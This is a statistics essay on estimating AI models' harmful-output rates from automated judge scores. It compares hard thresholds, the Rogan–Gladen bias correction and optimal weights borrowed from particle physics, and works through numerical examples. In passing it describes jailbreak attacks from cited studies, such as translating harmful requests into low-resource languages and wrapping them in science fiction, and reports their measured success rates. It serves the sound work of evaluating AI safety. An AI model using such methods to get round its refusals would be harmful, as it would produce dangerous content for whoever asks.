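# Soft weights or hard thresholds: estimating harmful-output rates from graded judge scores

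## How are judge scores turned into a harmful-output rate?

A harmful-output rate is the share of an AI system's outputs, on a stated set of prompts, that are harmful. Developers publish these rates when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models or attacks on models. There are usually too many outputs for people to read, so evaluators use an automated judge, which is either a trained classifier or a language model working from written instructions. The judge gives each output a graded score for harm. The evaluator picks a threshold on that scale, counts the outputs at or above it, and reports the count as a percentage of all outputs.

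Counting the outputs that score at or above a cut discards some of the information in the scores. On a scale from 1 to 5 with the cut at 4, a 4 counts the same as a 5, and a 3 counts the same as a 1. Particle physicists have a similar task when they estimate what share of their recorded collisions came from the process they are looking for. They showed that a weighted sum over all the scores can estimate that share with less random error than any count. But a harmful-output rate can also be biased, and in published evaluations the bias can easily be larger than the random error. A method from the 1970s corrects for this bias and works well with a hard cut.

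### From prompts to a percentage

The tested model, the AI system whose harmful-output rate evaluators want to estimate, answers every prompt in the set, and the judge scores every output. Each output also has, at least in principle, a gold label, which is the verdict, usually a human one, that counts as the truth about whether the output is harmful. The harmful-output rate, written θ, is the share of outputs whose gold label is harmful. Evaluators typically have a score for every output but gold labels for only a small fraction of them, or for none.

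*Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) describes how scoring changed over a few years in PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its failures). The first versions searched outputs for strings such as "Sorry" and treated a match as a refusal. Later versions added language-model judges, which return either a true/false verdict on whether the attack met its objective or a rating from 1 to 5 that the software rescales to a decimal. The judges wrongly flagged some off-topic replies and wrongly passed some harmful content that included disclaimers and polite words. To measure how often the judges erred, Microsoft's red team and outside experts spent months creating gold labels by grading several hundred prompt-response pairs by hand.

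A value of θ applies only to the prompt set used to measure it. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI measured a "safe completion rate" on conversations it had selected because existing models were handling them badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The statistical methods below cannot convert a rate on hard prompts into a rate on ordinary ones.

### Scales and cuts in current use

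Foundry, a Microsoft service on which developers test AI applications, rates violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content for severity from 0 to 7. Microsoft says that, by default, a score of 3 or less passes and anything higher fails. It calls the percentage of test cases above the threshold the "defect rate". On the hate scale, disparaging an individual without reference to any group scores 2 or 3 and passes, while insulting a social group scores 4 or 5 and fails.

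Bloom is a tool that writes test scenarios for a chosen behaviour, such as self-preservation, and runs a model through them. A judge then scores each run from 1 to 10. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, define the tool's main metric, the elicitation rate, as the share of runs that score 7 or more. They compared several judges with their own hand labels on 40 transcripts. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those labels and agreed with them most consistently at the two ends of the scale. This is decent evidence that the judge ranks transcripts roughly as a person would. But the elicitation rate depends on how many transcripts the judge puts on the wrong side of 7, and 40 transcripts spread over 12 behaviours are too few to show that for any one behaviour.

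A rubric's wording can also set the threshold for counting a response as harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1 reports a harmless response rate, the share of prompts on which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places before a conversation), the model's rate was 94.67%, which leaves a harmful-output rate of 5.33%. Anthropic describes the grading as deliberately conservative. The grader flagged many responses about illegal drugs for their procedural detail even though they discouraged use, which amounts to a low threshold. A new test of influence operations over several turns also sets a low threshold, since partial help towards a harmful end now counts as harmful even if the model stops short of finishing the job.

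The effect of the threshold on the harmful-output rate depends on how a judge's scores are distributed. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) took 1,040 outputs that two Llama models gave under a jailbreak attack (a prompt built to get round a model's refusals), had one person label them all, and ran eight automated evaluators on them. The person labelled 48 outputs (4.6%) as harmful. One judge, which scored from 1 to 5, also gave a rate of 4.6% with the threshold at 3, but 1.3% when only the top score counted as harmful, as in some studies. Another judge, which scored from 0 to 10, gave rates between 5.6% and 6.2% across the thresholds the researchers tried, because its scores were concentrated at 0 and 10.

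Swapping the judge can move the rate much further. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an October study of eight attacks, put 50 harmful requests to three small open-weight models. One of the attacks translates the request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translates the answers back. Here is what three evaluation procedures made of it:

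| Procedure | Successes in 150 cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching (no listed refusal phrase) | 144 | 96.0% |
| Fine-tuned classifier (score above 0.5) | 94 | 62.7% |
| Language model with a rubric (score above 0.5) | 4 | 2.7% |

The attack ranked first of the eight under both the keywords and the classifier, but last under the rubric. The rubric judge rates how specific and how convincing an answer is, each from 1 to 5, and rescales the two ratings to a joint score between 0 and 1. A refusal scores 0. In the published version of the rule, two ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5 and fail, while a 3 and a 4 pass.

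When Nguyen and colleagues read the final responses of one model, Vicuna, they found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains neither a refusal phrase nor any help, so the 96.0% is hard to believe. The 2.7% is not necessarily correct either, since the study had no gold labels to check it against. On another attack, which hides the request in layers of science fiction, the order was reversed, with the classifier finding no successes and the rubric judge finding 37.3%.

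These figures also count requests, whereas θ counts outputs. The translation attack produced four responses per request, and the keyword and rubric procedures counted a request as a success if any of the four succeeded. That rule makes false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless outputs, independently each time, it will wrongly flag at least one out of four about 11.5% of the time.

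### Sensitivity, specificity and J

Once the cut is fixed, two numbers describe the judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it does not flag, and 1 minus specificity is the false-positive rate. J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or equivalently sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. A perfect judge has J = 1, and a judge that flags at random has J = 0. Raising the cut can only lower sensitivity and raise specificity.

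Wan and colleagues report how many of the 48 harmful outputs each of four evaluators missed, and how many of the 992 harmless outputs each wrongly flagged. The other figures in this table come from dividing these counts.

| Evaluator | Misses | False flags | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 7 | 27 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 6.3% |
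| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 5.6% |

The human rate was 4.6%. OpenAI Moderation comes closest to it of the four, and it found 13 of the 48 harmful outputs. Its 45 false flags slightly more than made up for its 35 misses, which put its raw rate a point above the human one. So a raw rate near the truth is poor evidence that a judge is any good. (The labels come from a single annotator with a written criterion, and another annotator might shift all of these figures somewhat.)

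### Why the raw count is biased

In an invented example, a judge scores outputs from 1 to 5. Its scores follow the distribution f1 on truly harmful outputs and f0 on truly harmless ones. The tested model produces 1,000 outputs and its true harmful-output rate θ is 5%, so on average 50 outputs are harmful and 950 are harmless.

| Judge score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 (harmful outputs) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
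| f0 (harmless outputs) | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Expected harmful, of 50 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 15 | 20 |
| Expected harmless, of 950 | 760 | 114 | 47.5 | 19 | 9.5 |

With a cut at 4, the judge flags 35 of the 50 harmful outputs, a sensitivity of 0.70, and 28.5 of the 950 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 0.03. The difference between these rates, J, is 0.67. The judge flags 63.5 outputs in 1,000, so the raw count gives a harmful-output rate of 6.35%, while the true rate is 5%. For the same outputs, a cut at 3 would give 11.85% and a cut at 5 would give 2.95%.

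In general, a flagged output is either a harmful one that the judge caught or a harmless one that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives a straight line:

flagged share = J × θ + (1 − specificity)

The raw rate equals θ for every θ only if the line has slope 1 and starts at zero, which requires a perfect judge. Otherwise the line starts too high and rises too slowly. In the example, a model with no harmful outputs would still have a raw rate of 3%. If a developer halved the true rate from 5% to 2.5%, the raw rate would fall by only about a quarter, from 6.35% to about 4.7%.

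The two lines cross where false flags and misses cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) places the crossing at (1 − specificity) / (2 − specificity − sensitivity) for the share of correct answers, and the algebra is the same for harmful outputs. The raw count is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. In the example with a cut of 4, the crossing is at 9.1%. Safety evaluations often have true rates of a few per cent. Harmless outputs then far outnumber harmful ones, so even a small false-positive rate distorts the count more than a large miss rate does.

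The error can be much larger than 1.35 points. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of language models answering clinical questions, has a validation set of 120 answers. Its judge rated 44% of them unsafe, while the majority of the human raters rated 6.7% unsafe. The judge caught every unsafe answer, so the whole discrepancy comes from falsely flagging about 40% of the safe ones. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a judge score of 0.6 or more counted as a successful attack, and 40.0% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 met that threshold. People then read every flagged response and found actionable harmful content in none. The judge had often given structured refusals credit for following the requested format. Since people checked only the flagged responses, 0.0% is a lower bound on the true rate,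 but it seems safe to say that the 40.0% reflects the judge's errors rather than harmful output.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If sensitivity and specificity are known, the straight line can run backwards. Subtract the false-positive rate from the flagged share, then divide by J:

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / J

For the example at a cut of 4, this gives (0.0635 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.67 = 0.0335 / 0.67 = 5%. The other cuts, each with its own sensitivity and specificity, also give 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating prevalence from imperfect tests, and both Lee and colleagues and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) have since proposed it for language-model judges. The formula requires a nonzero J. If a judge flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, J is zero and the flagged share does not depend on θ, so θ cannot be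 recovered from it.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a language model's judgments of whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The correction changed the share of matching pairs by less than a percentage point where the raw share was around 20%, and changed it most where the raw share was only 5 to 8%. This pattern follows from the formula, which for this judge leaves a raw share of almost exactly 20% unchanged but lowers a raw 5% to 2.1%.

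The formula requires sensitivity and specificity estimates that hold for the outputs under evaluation, and a judge's errors can differ from one tested model to another. The estimates must also be based on enough gold labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of models that recommend items missing from a catalogue, estimated specificity for the film catalogue MovieLens from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The corrected rate is negative whenever the flagged share is smaller than the estimated false-positive rate. This can happen by chance even with a well-measured judge if θ is close to zero.

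### Bias and variance

Bias is the difference between an estimator's average result, over many repetitions of the same evaluation, and the true rate. Variance measures how widely individual results scatter around that average. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is in percentage points.

In the example, the raw count at a cut of 4 has a bias of 1.35 points and, with 1,000 outputs, a standard error of 0.77 points. Judging 10,000 outputs would reduce the standard error to 0.24 points. The bias would stay at 1.35 points, so the narrower error bar would still be around the wrong rate, 6.35%.

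The Rogan–Gladen correction removes the bias and pays for it in variance, because dividing by J stretches the random error along with everything else. With sensitivity and specificity known exactly, the standard error of the corrected rate is

√(flagged share × (1 − flagged share) / n) / J

where n is the number of judged outputs. That comes to 0.77 / 0.67, or 1.15 points, and a single run of 1,000 outputs would typically report 5% give or take 2.3. When the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, their errors widen the interval further.

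A soft weight is a number assigned to each score level, which the evaluator averages over the outputs instead of using a 0/1 count. The raw average is generally biased too, but a correction of the same form removes the bias, so soft weights are no better than a hard threshold in that respect. Any advantage would have to come from lower variance, if using all five score levels can bring the 1.15 points down without judging more outputs.

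## What did physicists prove about weighting events instead of selecting them?

An evaluator can replace the 0/1 count with any set of weights over the score levels, so they need to know which set gives the least random error. Particle physicists solved a problem of the same form in the 1990s.

A collider smashes beams of particles together, and a detector records the directions and energies of whatever comes out. Each recorded collision is an event. Some events come from the process physicists want to study (the signal), and the others come from ordinary processes that leave similar traces (the background). Physicists can seldom tell for certain which kind a single event is, but they can use theory to predict how the measured quantities should be distributed in each kind. They want to estimate the share of events that are signal. In a safety evaluation, the events are the tested model's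 outputs and the measured quantity is the judge's score. The harmful outputs are the signal, the harmless ones are the background, and θ is the share of outputs that are harmful.

Physicists usually use a selection cut. They pick a region where signal is relatively common, such as events above some energy, count the events inside it, and correct the count for the background that gets in and the signal that stays out. In a 2002 conference talk, *Quasi-optimal observables vs. event selection cuts*, Tkachov objected that selecting events is only an auxiliary step. The aim is usually to estimate a parameter, which doesn't require accepting or rejecting individual events.

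### One estimator for every weight

Let w(x) be the weight given to score x. Its average is μ1 over harmful outputs and μ0 over harmless ones, and both follow from the score distributions:

μ1 = Σ w(x) f1(x)  and  μ0 = Σ w(x) f0(x)

A share θ of the outputs is harmful, so the expected average of w over all outputs is μ0 + θ(μ1 − μ0). Solving for θ gives the general estimator:

estimate of θ = (sample mean of w − μ0) / (μ1 − μ0)

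This is an instance of the method of moments, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1894. It is unbiased for any weight, as long as μ1 and μ0 differ. For example, the weight can be the judge's raw score from 1 to 5. In the worked example, harmful outputs score 3.90 on average and harmless ones 1.32. If 5% of outputs are harmful, the expected mean score is 1.449, and (1.449 − 1.32) / (3.90 − 1.32) gives 5%.

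A threshold is a weight w that equals 1 at or above the cut and 0 below it. With this weight, the sample mean of w is the flagged share, μ1 is the sensitivity, μ0 is the false-positive rate and μ1 − μ0 is J, so the general estimator becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Adding a constant to every weight, or multiplying all of them by a constant, changes nothing, because the constants cancel. Only the relative spacing of the weights matters, and it affects only the variance. For n independent outputs the variance of the estimate is

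Var(w) / (n (μ1 − μ0)²)

where Var(w) is the variance of the weight over single outputs. A good weight keeps harmful and harmless outputs far apart on average without scattering much itself.

### The weight with the smallest variance

The proof needs two more symbols. Let p(x) = θ f1(x) + (1 − θ) f0(x) be the share of all outputs that get score x, and let

s(x) = (f1(x) − f0(x)) / p(x)

This is the derivative of ln p(x) with respect to θ. It measures by what proportion score x becomes more or less common as the harmful-output rate rises. (Statisticians call s the score function, which has nothing to do with a judge's scores.)

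The gap between the two means is Σ w(x) (f1(x) − f0(x)). Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) turns this into Σ p(x) w(x) s(x), the average of w times s over all outputs. The average of s alone is Σ f1(x) − Σ f0(x) = 1 − 1 = 0. When one of two quantities averages zero, the average of their product is their covariance, so

μ1 − μ0 = Cov(w, s)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large a covariance can be:

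Cov(w, s)² ≤ Var(w) × Var(s)

The two sides are equal only if w = a + b s for some constants a and b. Putting this into the variance formula gives

variance of the estimate = Var(w) / (n Cov(w, s)²) ≥ 1 / (n Var(s))

So s has the smallest variance of any weight, and only shifted and rescaled copies of s match it. Physicists call such a weight an optimal observable.

The efficiency of a weight is the smallest achievable variance divided by the variance obtained with that weight. By the same algebra, it equals the squared correlation between w and s. An evaluator can therefore compare a cut, the raw score and any other scheme by calculating one correlation for each.

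*Approaching the parameter estimation quality of maximum likelihood via generalized moments* (Tkachov, 2000) shows that for any parameter, not just a mixing share, the best weight is the derivative of the log density with respect to that parameter. In one example, the parameter is the position of a peak, such as the mass of a particle. The best weight is then small at the top of the peak, where most events lie, and large with opposite signs on the two slopes, where shifting the peak changes the density most.

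### The weight as a probability

For a mixture, the optimal weight has a more familiar form. Bayes' rule says that an output with score x is harmful with probability

r(x) = θ f1(x) / p(x)

A little algebra shows that s(x) = (r(x) − θ) / (θ(1 − θ)). For a fixed θ this is only a shift and a rescaling, so r and s give the same estimate. The best weight for an output is the probability that it is harmful, given its score. These are the values in the worked example:

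| Judge score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio f1/f0 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 3 | 15 | 40 |
| Optimal weight s at θ = 5% | −0.98 | −0.17 | 1.82 | 8.24 | 13.22 |
| Probability of harm r at θ = 5% | 0.003 | 0.042 | 0.136 | 0.441 | 0.678 |

The evaluator in effect counts each output as a fraction of a harmful one. Of 1,000 outputs, 34 should score 4, and together they count as 15 harmful outputs. A score of 2 is nearly as common among harmful outputs as among harmless ones, so it provides little information about θ, and its s is close to zero.

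The fractions need the same correction as any other weight, though. To calculate r, the evaluator has to assume a rate, and the plain average of the probabilities is biased towards that rate. If r is calculated for a rate of 10% when the true rate is 5%, the average is 7.4%. Subtracting μ0 and dividing by μ1 − μ0 corrects it to 5%.

### Maximum likelihood and the limit on precision

The Cauchy–Schwarz argument covers only weighted averages, but the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard statistical theorem from the 1940s, applies to every unbiased estimator of θ from n independent scores. None can have a variance below 1 / (n Var(s)), which the optimal weight attains. Var(s) is the Fisher information, the amount of information about θ in a single score. A more informative judge would raise it, but no further processing of the same judge's scores can.

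Maximum likelihood, the textbook method, also reaches this limit when the sample is large. It picks the θ under which the observed scores are most probable, and at that θ the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero:

Σ s(xᵢ) = 0, summed over the outputs

As Tkachov points out, this is the same as setting the average of the optimal weight equal to its expected value, so the two methods use the same function of the data. For complicated collisions, physicists often have no usable formula for the likelihood, and then a weighted average is much easier to compute. With five score levels, either method takes a fraction of a second. Weights appeal to an evaluator because they are easy to publish and check, and because the estimate is unbiased at any sample size if the weights are fixed in advance.

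### Choosing weights before knowing the rate

The optimal weight depends on θ, the unknown parameter. In *Anomalous three gauge boson couplings in e+e- → W+W- and "optimal" strategies* (1998), Diehl and Nachtmann concluded that no single weight is optimal for all values of θ. They suggested starting from a guess, estimating θ, rebuilding the weights around the estimate and repeating.

In practice the guess can be quite poor. The next table gives the weights for four assumed rates, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last column shows how much the variance exceeds the minimum when the true rate is 5%.

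| Assumed rate | Score 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Extra variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 1 | 7.4% |
| 5% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1 | none |
| 10% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1 | 44% |

Assuming double the true rate raises the variance by 1.7% and the standard error by less than 1%. The loss is small because efficiency is a squared correlation that reaches its maximum of 1 at the optimal weight, and small changes near a maximum have little effect. Morozov, Lokhov and Tkachov (2020), in *Error estimation in the method of quasi-optimal weights*, state that the loss from a wrong starting value shrinks with the square of the distance between the assumed and the true parameter. In the example, assuming a rate of 7.5% instead of 10% cuts the loss from 1.7% to 0.5%.

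The rule holds only for small errors, and the bottom row of the table shows the effect a large one can have. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples could easily lead to such an error, because its probabilities are based on a harmful rate of 50%. Using them as weights when the actual rate is 5% wastes almost a third of the data.

Iteration quickly corrects a poor initial guess of the rate. Suppose 1,000 outputs are split 750, 122, 58, 38 and 32 across scores 1 to 5. Weights for an assumed rate of 10% give an estimate of 6.07%. Weights rebuilt for 6.07% give 6.01%, and a third round gives 6.01% again. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, since the average of s is zero at the assumed rate. *Optimal observables and phase-space ambiguities*, by Nachtmann and Nagel, describes similar behaviour in a harder problem, a test on simulated collisions with several unknown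 parameters, where about three rounds were enough to recover the true values within their errors.

The variance formula assumes that the weights do not depend on the data, but weights from repeated rounds do. Morozov and colleagues warn that the formula then understates the error, and they know of no general correction. An evaluator who has a rough rate from an earlier version of the tested model can avoid the problem by using that rate to fix the weights in advance.

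### From the top quark to a general rule

David Atwood and Amarjit Soni published the first version of the proof in 1992. They wanted to measure a dipole moment of the top quark, which slightly changes the distribution of the quark's decay products. They wrote the distribution as Σ0 + λΣ1, where Σ0 and Σ1 are known and λ is small and unknown, and found that the best weight is Σ1/Σ0. They repeated the proof in a later review with two co-authors, *CP Violation in Top Physics*. The proof splits any weight into a multiple of Σ1/Σ0 and a remainder. The remainder adds noise but no sensitivity to λ, so the best weight has none. For a mixture with θ close to zero, the same method gives f1/f0 as the weight.

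The review also compares a smooth weight with a crude one for measuring how strongly an angular distribution tilts to one side. The best weight is the cosine of the angle, while the crude one uses only the cosine's sign. Their sensitivities are in the ratio of 1/3 to 1/4, so the crude weight needs a third more events for the same precision. The review mentions other studies in which optimal weights improved on "naive" ones by as much as a factor of ten. Physicists had picked those naive weights by hand from simple combinations of energies and momenta, so the factor is a poor guide to what an evaluator would gain over a well-placed cut.

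A year later, Davier, Duflot and colleagues (1993), in *The optimal method for the measurement of tau polarization*, approached the problem through maximum likelihood. They noticed that the likelihood depends on an event only through the ratio of the signal density to the background density. This one number per event contains all the information about the signal share, however many quantities the detector measures. An evaluator can therefore merge two score levels with the same f1/f0 without losing information about the harmful-output rate.

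In *Optimal observables for the measurement of three gauge boson couplings*, Diehl and Nachtmann (1994) extended the method to several unknown parameters at once and connected it with the Cramér–Rao bound. In a 1998 paper, they dropped the requirement that the parameters be small and proved that the optimal set of weights is unique, apart from shifts and linear recombinations.

Gunion, Grzadkowski and He produced the version closest to a judge's scores in 1996. They considered a distribution that is a sum of known shapes with unknown coefficients. Brzeziński, Grządkowski and Hioki summarise the result in *Effects of Non-Standard Interactions for the Energy Spectrum of Secondary Leptons*: the best weight for each coefficient is a particular combination of the known shapes, divided by the total distribution. With two shapes, f1 and f0, this weight is again the probability of harm, shifted and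 rescaled.

Tkachov reached the general rule without knowing about the earlier work. He had been studying jets, the sprays of particles that quarks leave in a detector, and after checking a dozen or so statistics textbooks he believed the rule was new. Soni, and later Diehl, Nachtmann and Nagel, told him about the earlier papers. In notes added to his 2002 talk, he credited them and complained that the result had remained "esoteric knowledge" among specialists in one area of physics.

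Little of the underlying mathematics was new by then. Statisticians had known about the derivative of the log density and the bound on the variance for decades, and the physicists mainly added a practical recipe for weighting events. Morozov and colleagues report that this recipe helped to complete the analysis of the Troitsk neutrino-mass experiment after several years of difficulties. *Optimal sensitivity of anomalous charged triple gauge couplings through W boson helicity* (2024) applies the approach to the same kind of couplings that Diehl and Nachtmann studied.

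### When is a cut good enough?

Tkachov concluded from the theorem that the optimal weight for a signal share is, in practice, a continuous function. He argued that any procedure based on 0/1 cuts therefore loses information and gives larger errors, however carefully the cut is chosen. He illustrated the loss with a factor of 1.6, but his calculation compares the relative scatter of two averages, not the errors on a signal share.

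A cut is exactly optimal when the probability of harm takes only two values, one on each side of the cut. A judge that answers only yes or no always meets this condition. A graded judge meets it if f1/f0 has one value at every level above the cut and another at every level below. In the worked example the ratio is different at all five levels, so no cut is exactly optimal.

But a cut may lose very little, and Tkachov's own second-order result weakens his case against cuts, because a step function that follows the optimal weight closely enough is nearly optimal too. Tkachov had written in an earlier lecture, *Quasi-optimal observables*, that ordinary cuts "fully agree" with his prescription, because the optimal weight is close to zero where background dominates. A cut probably loses little for the judge in Wan and colleagues' study whose scores piled up at 0 and 10, since few outputs fall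 in between. The theorem guarantees that a cut cannot beat the optimal weight, but the size of the gap depends entirely on f1 and f0.

### What the proof assumes

The result rests on four assumptions, given here in the terms of a harmful-output rate.

1. **The evaluator knows f1 and f0.** Both the weights and the two means μ1 and μ0 come from them.
2. **The evaluation has the same f1 and f0.** Only θ may differ between the data behind the two distributions and the outputs under evaluation. This is the stable-distribution assumption, which statisticians call label shift or prior probability shift.
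3. **There are only two classes.** Every output is either harmful, with scores that follow f1, or harmless, with scores that follow f0. The formula that Brzeziński and colleagues use can take in further classes with known distributions, but the extra unknowns can be expensive. In their top-quark example, the error on one coefficient was 3.6 times as large when they had to estimate a second, similar one from the same data.
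4. **The outputs are independent.** Several answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. This does not bias the estimate, but it usually makes the true variance larger than the formula says.

Physicists satisfy the first assumption with simulation. A program called an event generator draws random collisions according to a theory, and a second program simulates the detector's response. Because the physicists choose which process to simulate, they know the class of every simulated event, and they can produce as many events as their computers allow. *W+W- production and triple gauge boson couplings at LEP energies*, an analysis of data from CERN's LEP collider, used collisions simulated with different values of the unknown couplings to obtain the expected distributions of the optimal observable, then fitted those distributions to the real data.

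Diehl and Nachtmann recommended using a simple approximation of the theory for the weights, since these have to be calculated for every possible event, and the best available simulation for the few averages that convert the mean weight into an estimate. Approximate weights only make the estimate less precise, but errors in the averages bias it. For a judge, those averages are μ1 and μ0, and evaluators have to estimate both from gold labels because they have no theory from which to simulate the scores of truly harmful outputs.

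## How much precision does a threshold lose when the distributions are known?

An evaluator who knows f1 and f0 exactly can calculate how much less precise a cut is than the optimal weight before judging any outputs. In the worked example, the standard error is about 5% above the minimum with a cut at 4 and 64% above it with a cut at 2.

### Efficiency as a squared correlation

The efficiency of a weight w is its squared correlation with the optimal weight s:

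efficiency = Cov(w, s)² / (Var(w) × Var(s))

In the worked example, a cut at 4 has a correlation of 0.949 with the optimal weight, so its efficiency is 0.90. With the optimal weight, 900 outputs would give the same precision as 1,000 with the cut.

For a cut, Cov(w, s) is J and Var(w) is the flagged share times the unflagged share. The most efficient cut is therefore the one with the largest value of

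J² / (flagged share × (1 − flagged share))

Tasche (2021), in *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, rewrites the smallest achievable variance in terms of r, the probability that an output is harmful given its score:

smallest variance = θ²(1 − θ)² / (n × Var(r))

This follows from s = (r − θ) / (θ(1 − θ)). A useless judge gives every output the same probability, so Var(r) is zero and the variance is infinite. A perfect judge gives every output a probability of 0 or 1, so Var(r) is θ(1 − θ) and the formula reduces to θ(1 − θ)/n, the ordinary sampling variance of a share. The judge in the worked example has Var(r) = 0.0189, which gives a standard error of 1.09 points at n = 1,000, compared with 0.69 points for a perfect judge.

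The formula shows that a classifier's accuracy matters even when only the total is of interest, because a judge whose probabilities lie closer to 0 and 1 has a larger Var(r) and so a smaller error. Tasche wanted to settle a disagreement on this point among researchers who estimate class shares, some of whom had argued that a mediocre classifier is good enough because a correction removes the bias anyway. Tasche also connects Var(r) with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the 0/1 truth. For a judge with correct probabilities, the Brier score is θ(1 − θ) − Var(r), so lowering it also lowers the smallest achievable error.

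### The worked example

The table compares the optimal weight with the four possible cuts and with the plain mean of the judge's scores. All six estimators include the correction that removes the bias.

| Weight | Standard error at n = 1,000 (points) | Efficiency | Outputs needed to match the optimal weight at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weight | 1.09 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Cut at 4 | 1.15 | 90% | 1,110 |
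| Raw mean score | 1.17 | 87% | 1,150 |
| Cut at 3 | 1.33 | 68% | 1,480 |
| Cut at 5 | 1.37 | 63% | 1,580 |
| Cut at 2 | 1.79 | 37% | 2,700 |

An evaluator who already uses a cut at 4 gains very little precision from soft weights. Judging another 110 outputs would add as much precision, and with an automated judge that probably takes less effort than explaining a new estimator to readers. Moving the cut from 3 to 4 improves precision more than switching from a cut at 4 to the optimal weight.

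The raw mean score uses all five levels but is slightly less precise than the cut at 4. If the weights run from 0 for a score of 1 to 1 for a score of 5, the raw mean gives a score of 2 a weight of 0.25 and a score of 3 a weight of 0.5, while the optimal weights are 0.06 and 0.20. About 160 harmless outputs in every 1,000 score 2 or 3, and random variation in their number adds noise to the raw mean.

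The usual rules for choosing a cut don't find the best one here. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) describes two of them: taking the cut with the largest J, or the cut where sensitivity is 50%. The first rule gives a cut of 3, where J is 0.77, compared with 0.67 at 4. The second gives a cut of 5, where sensitivity is nearest to 50%. Both cuts have efficiencies below 70%. The cut at 2 also has a higher J (0.75) than the cut at 4, but it flags a fifth of all harmless outputs. With 950 harmless outputs in 1,000, the random variation in those false flags obscures the signal from the harmful ones.

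Valassi (2020), in *Optimising HEP parameter fits via Monte Carlo weight derivative regression*, gives a rule from particle physics that works better. It rates an analysis by the share of information it keeps relative to a detector that identifies every event correctly. For a count above a cut, this share equals the sensitivity times the purity, where purity is the fraction of flagged events that are signal. In the worked example the share is 0.39 for a cut at 4, 0.30 at 3, 0.27 at 5 and 0.19 at 2, the same ranking as in the table. Valassi's formula is for experiments in which theory predicts the amount of background, so it is only approximate for a harmful-output rate. Using the whole score distribution raises the share to 0.43, so the cut at 4 is again about 10% below the best achievable.

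The standard errors in the table are for the rate over many outputs of the same kind. Kloos and colleagues give a variance formula for the corrected count that leaves out the chance variation in how many harmful outputs the sample contains. For the cut at 4, this formula gives a standard error of 0.92 points instead of 1.15. It is appropriate if the evaluator only wants to know how many of these 1,000 outputs are harmful. With it, the optimal weight has a standard error of 0.85 points, and the efficiency of the cut falls from 90% to 84%.

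### How the gap depends on the harmful-output rate

The best cut and the size of the gap both change with θ. These are the efficiencies for the same judge at four true rates:

| True rate | Cut at 3 | Cut at 4 | Cut at 5 | Raw mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| 5% | 68% | 90% | 63% | 87% |
| 20% | 88% | 87% | 50% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% | 73% | 35% | 95% |

A strict cut does better when harm is rare, because false flags are then the main source of noise. When harm is common, a strict cut misses too many harmful outputs, and a cut at 3 works better. If an evaluator chose the cut on a hard prompt set with a 50% harm rate and kept it for ordinary prompts with a 1% rate, efficiency would fall from 90% to 48%.

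Soft weights improve most on thresholds when the harmful-output rate is low. At a rate of 1%, even the best threshold needs about 20% more outputs than the optimal weight to reach the same precision. The raw mean also does badly at that rate, but it is almost optimal at a rate of 20%. Tasche finds a similar pattern for continuous scores, where the optimal method improves most on the raw mean when one class is much larger than the other.

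### Continuous scores

Some judges return a probability or another continuous score. A standard model for such scores uses two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, one for harmful outputs and one for harmless ones. The distance between their means, in standard deviations, measures how well the judge separates the two kinds of output.

Suppose first that the judge is very weak and the means are only a small distance d apart. The ratio f1/f0 then rises almost in a straight line with the score, so the score itself is the optimal weight. It provides information of about d² per output. A cut at the median flags half of the outputs, so the flagged share times the unflagged share is 1/4. J is approximately d times the height of the normal curve at its centre, which is d/√(2π). The information that the cut keeps is

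J² / (1/4) = 4 × d²/(2π) = (2/π) × d²

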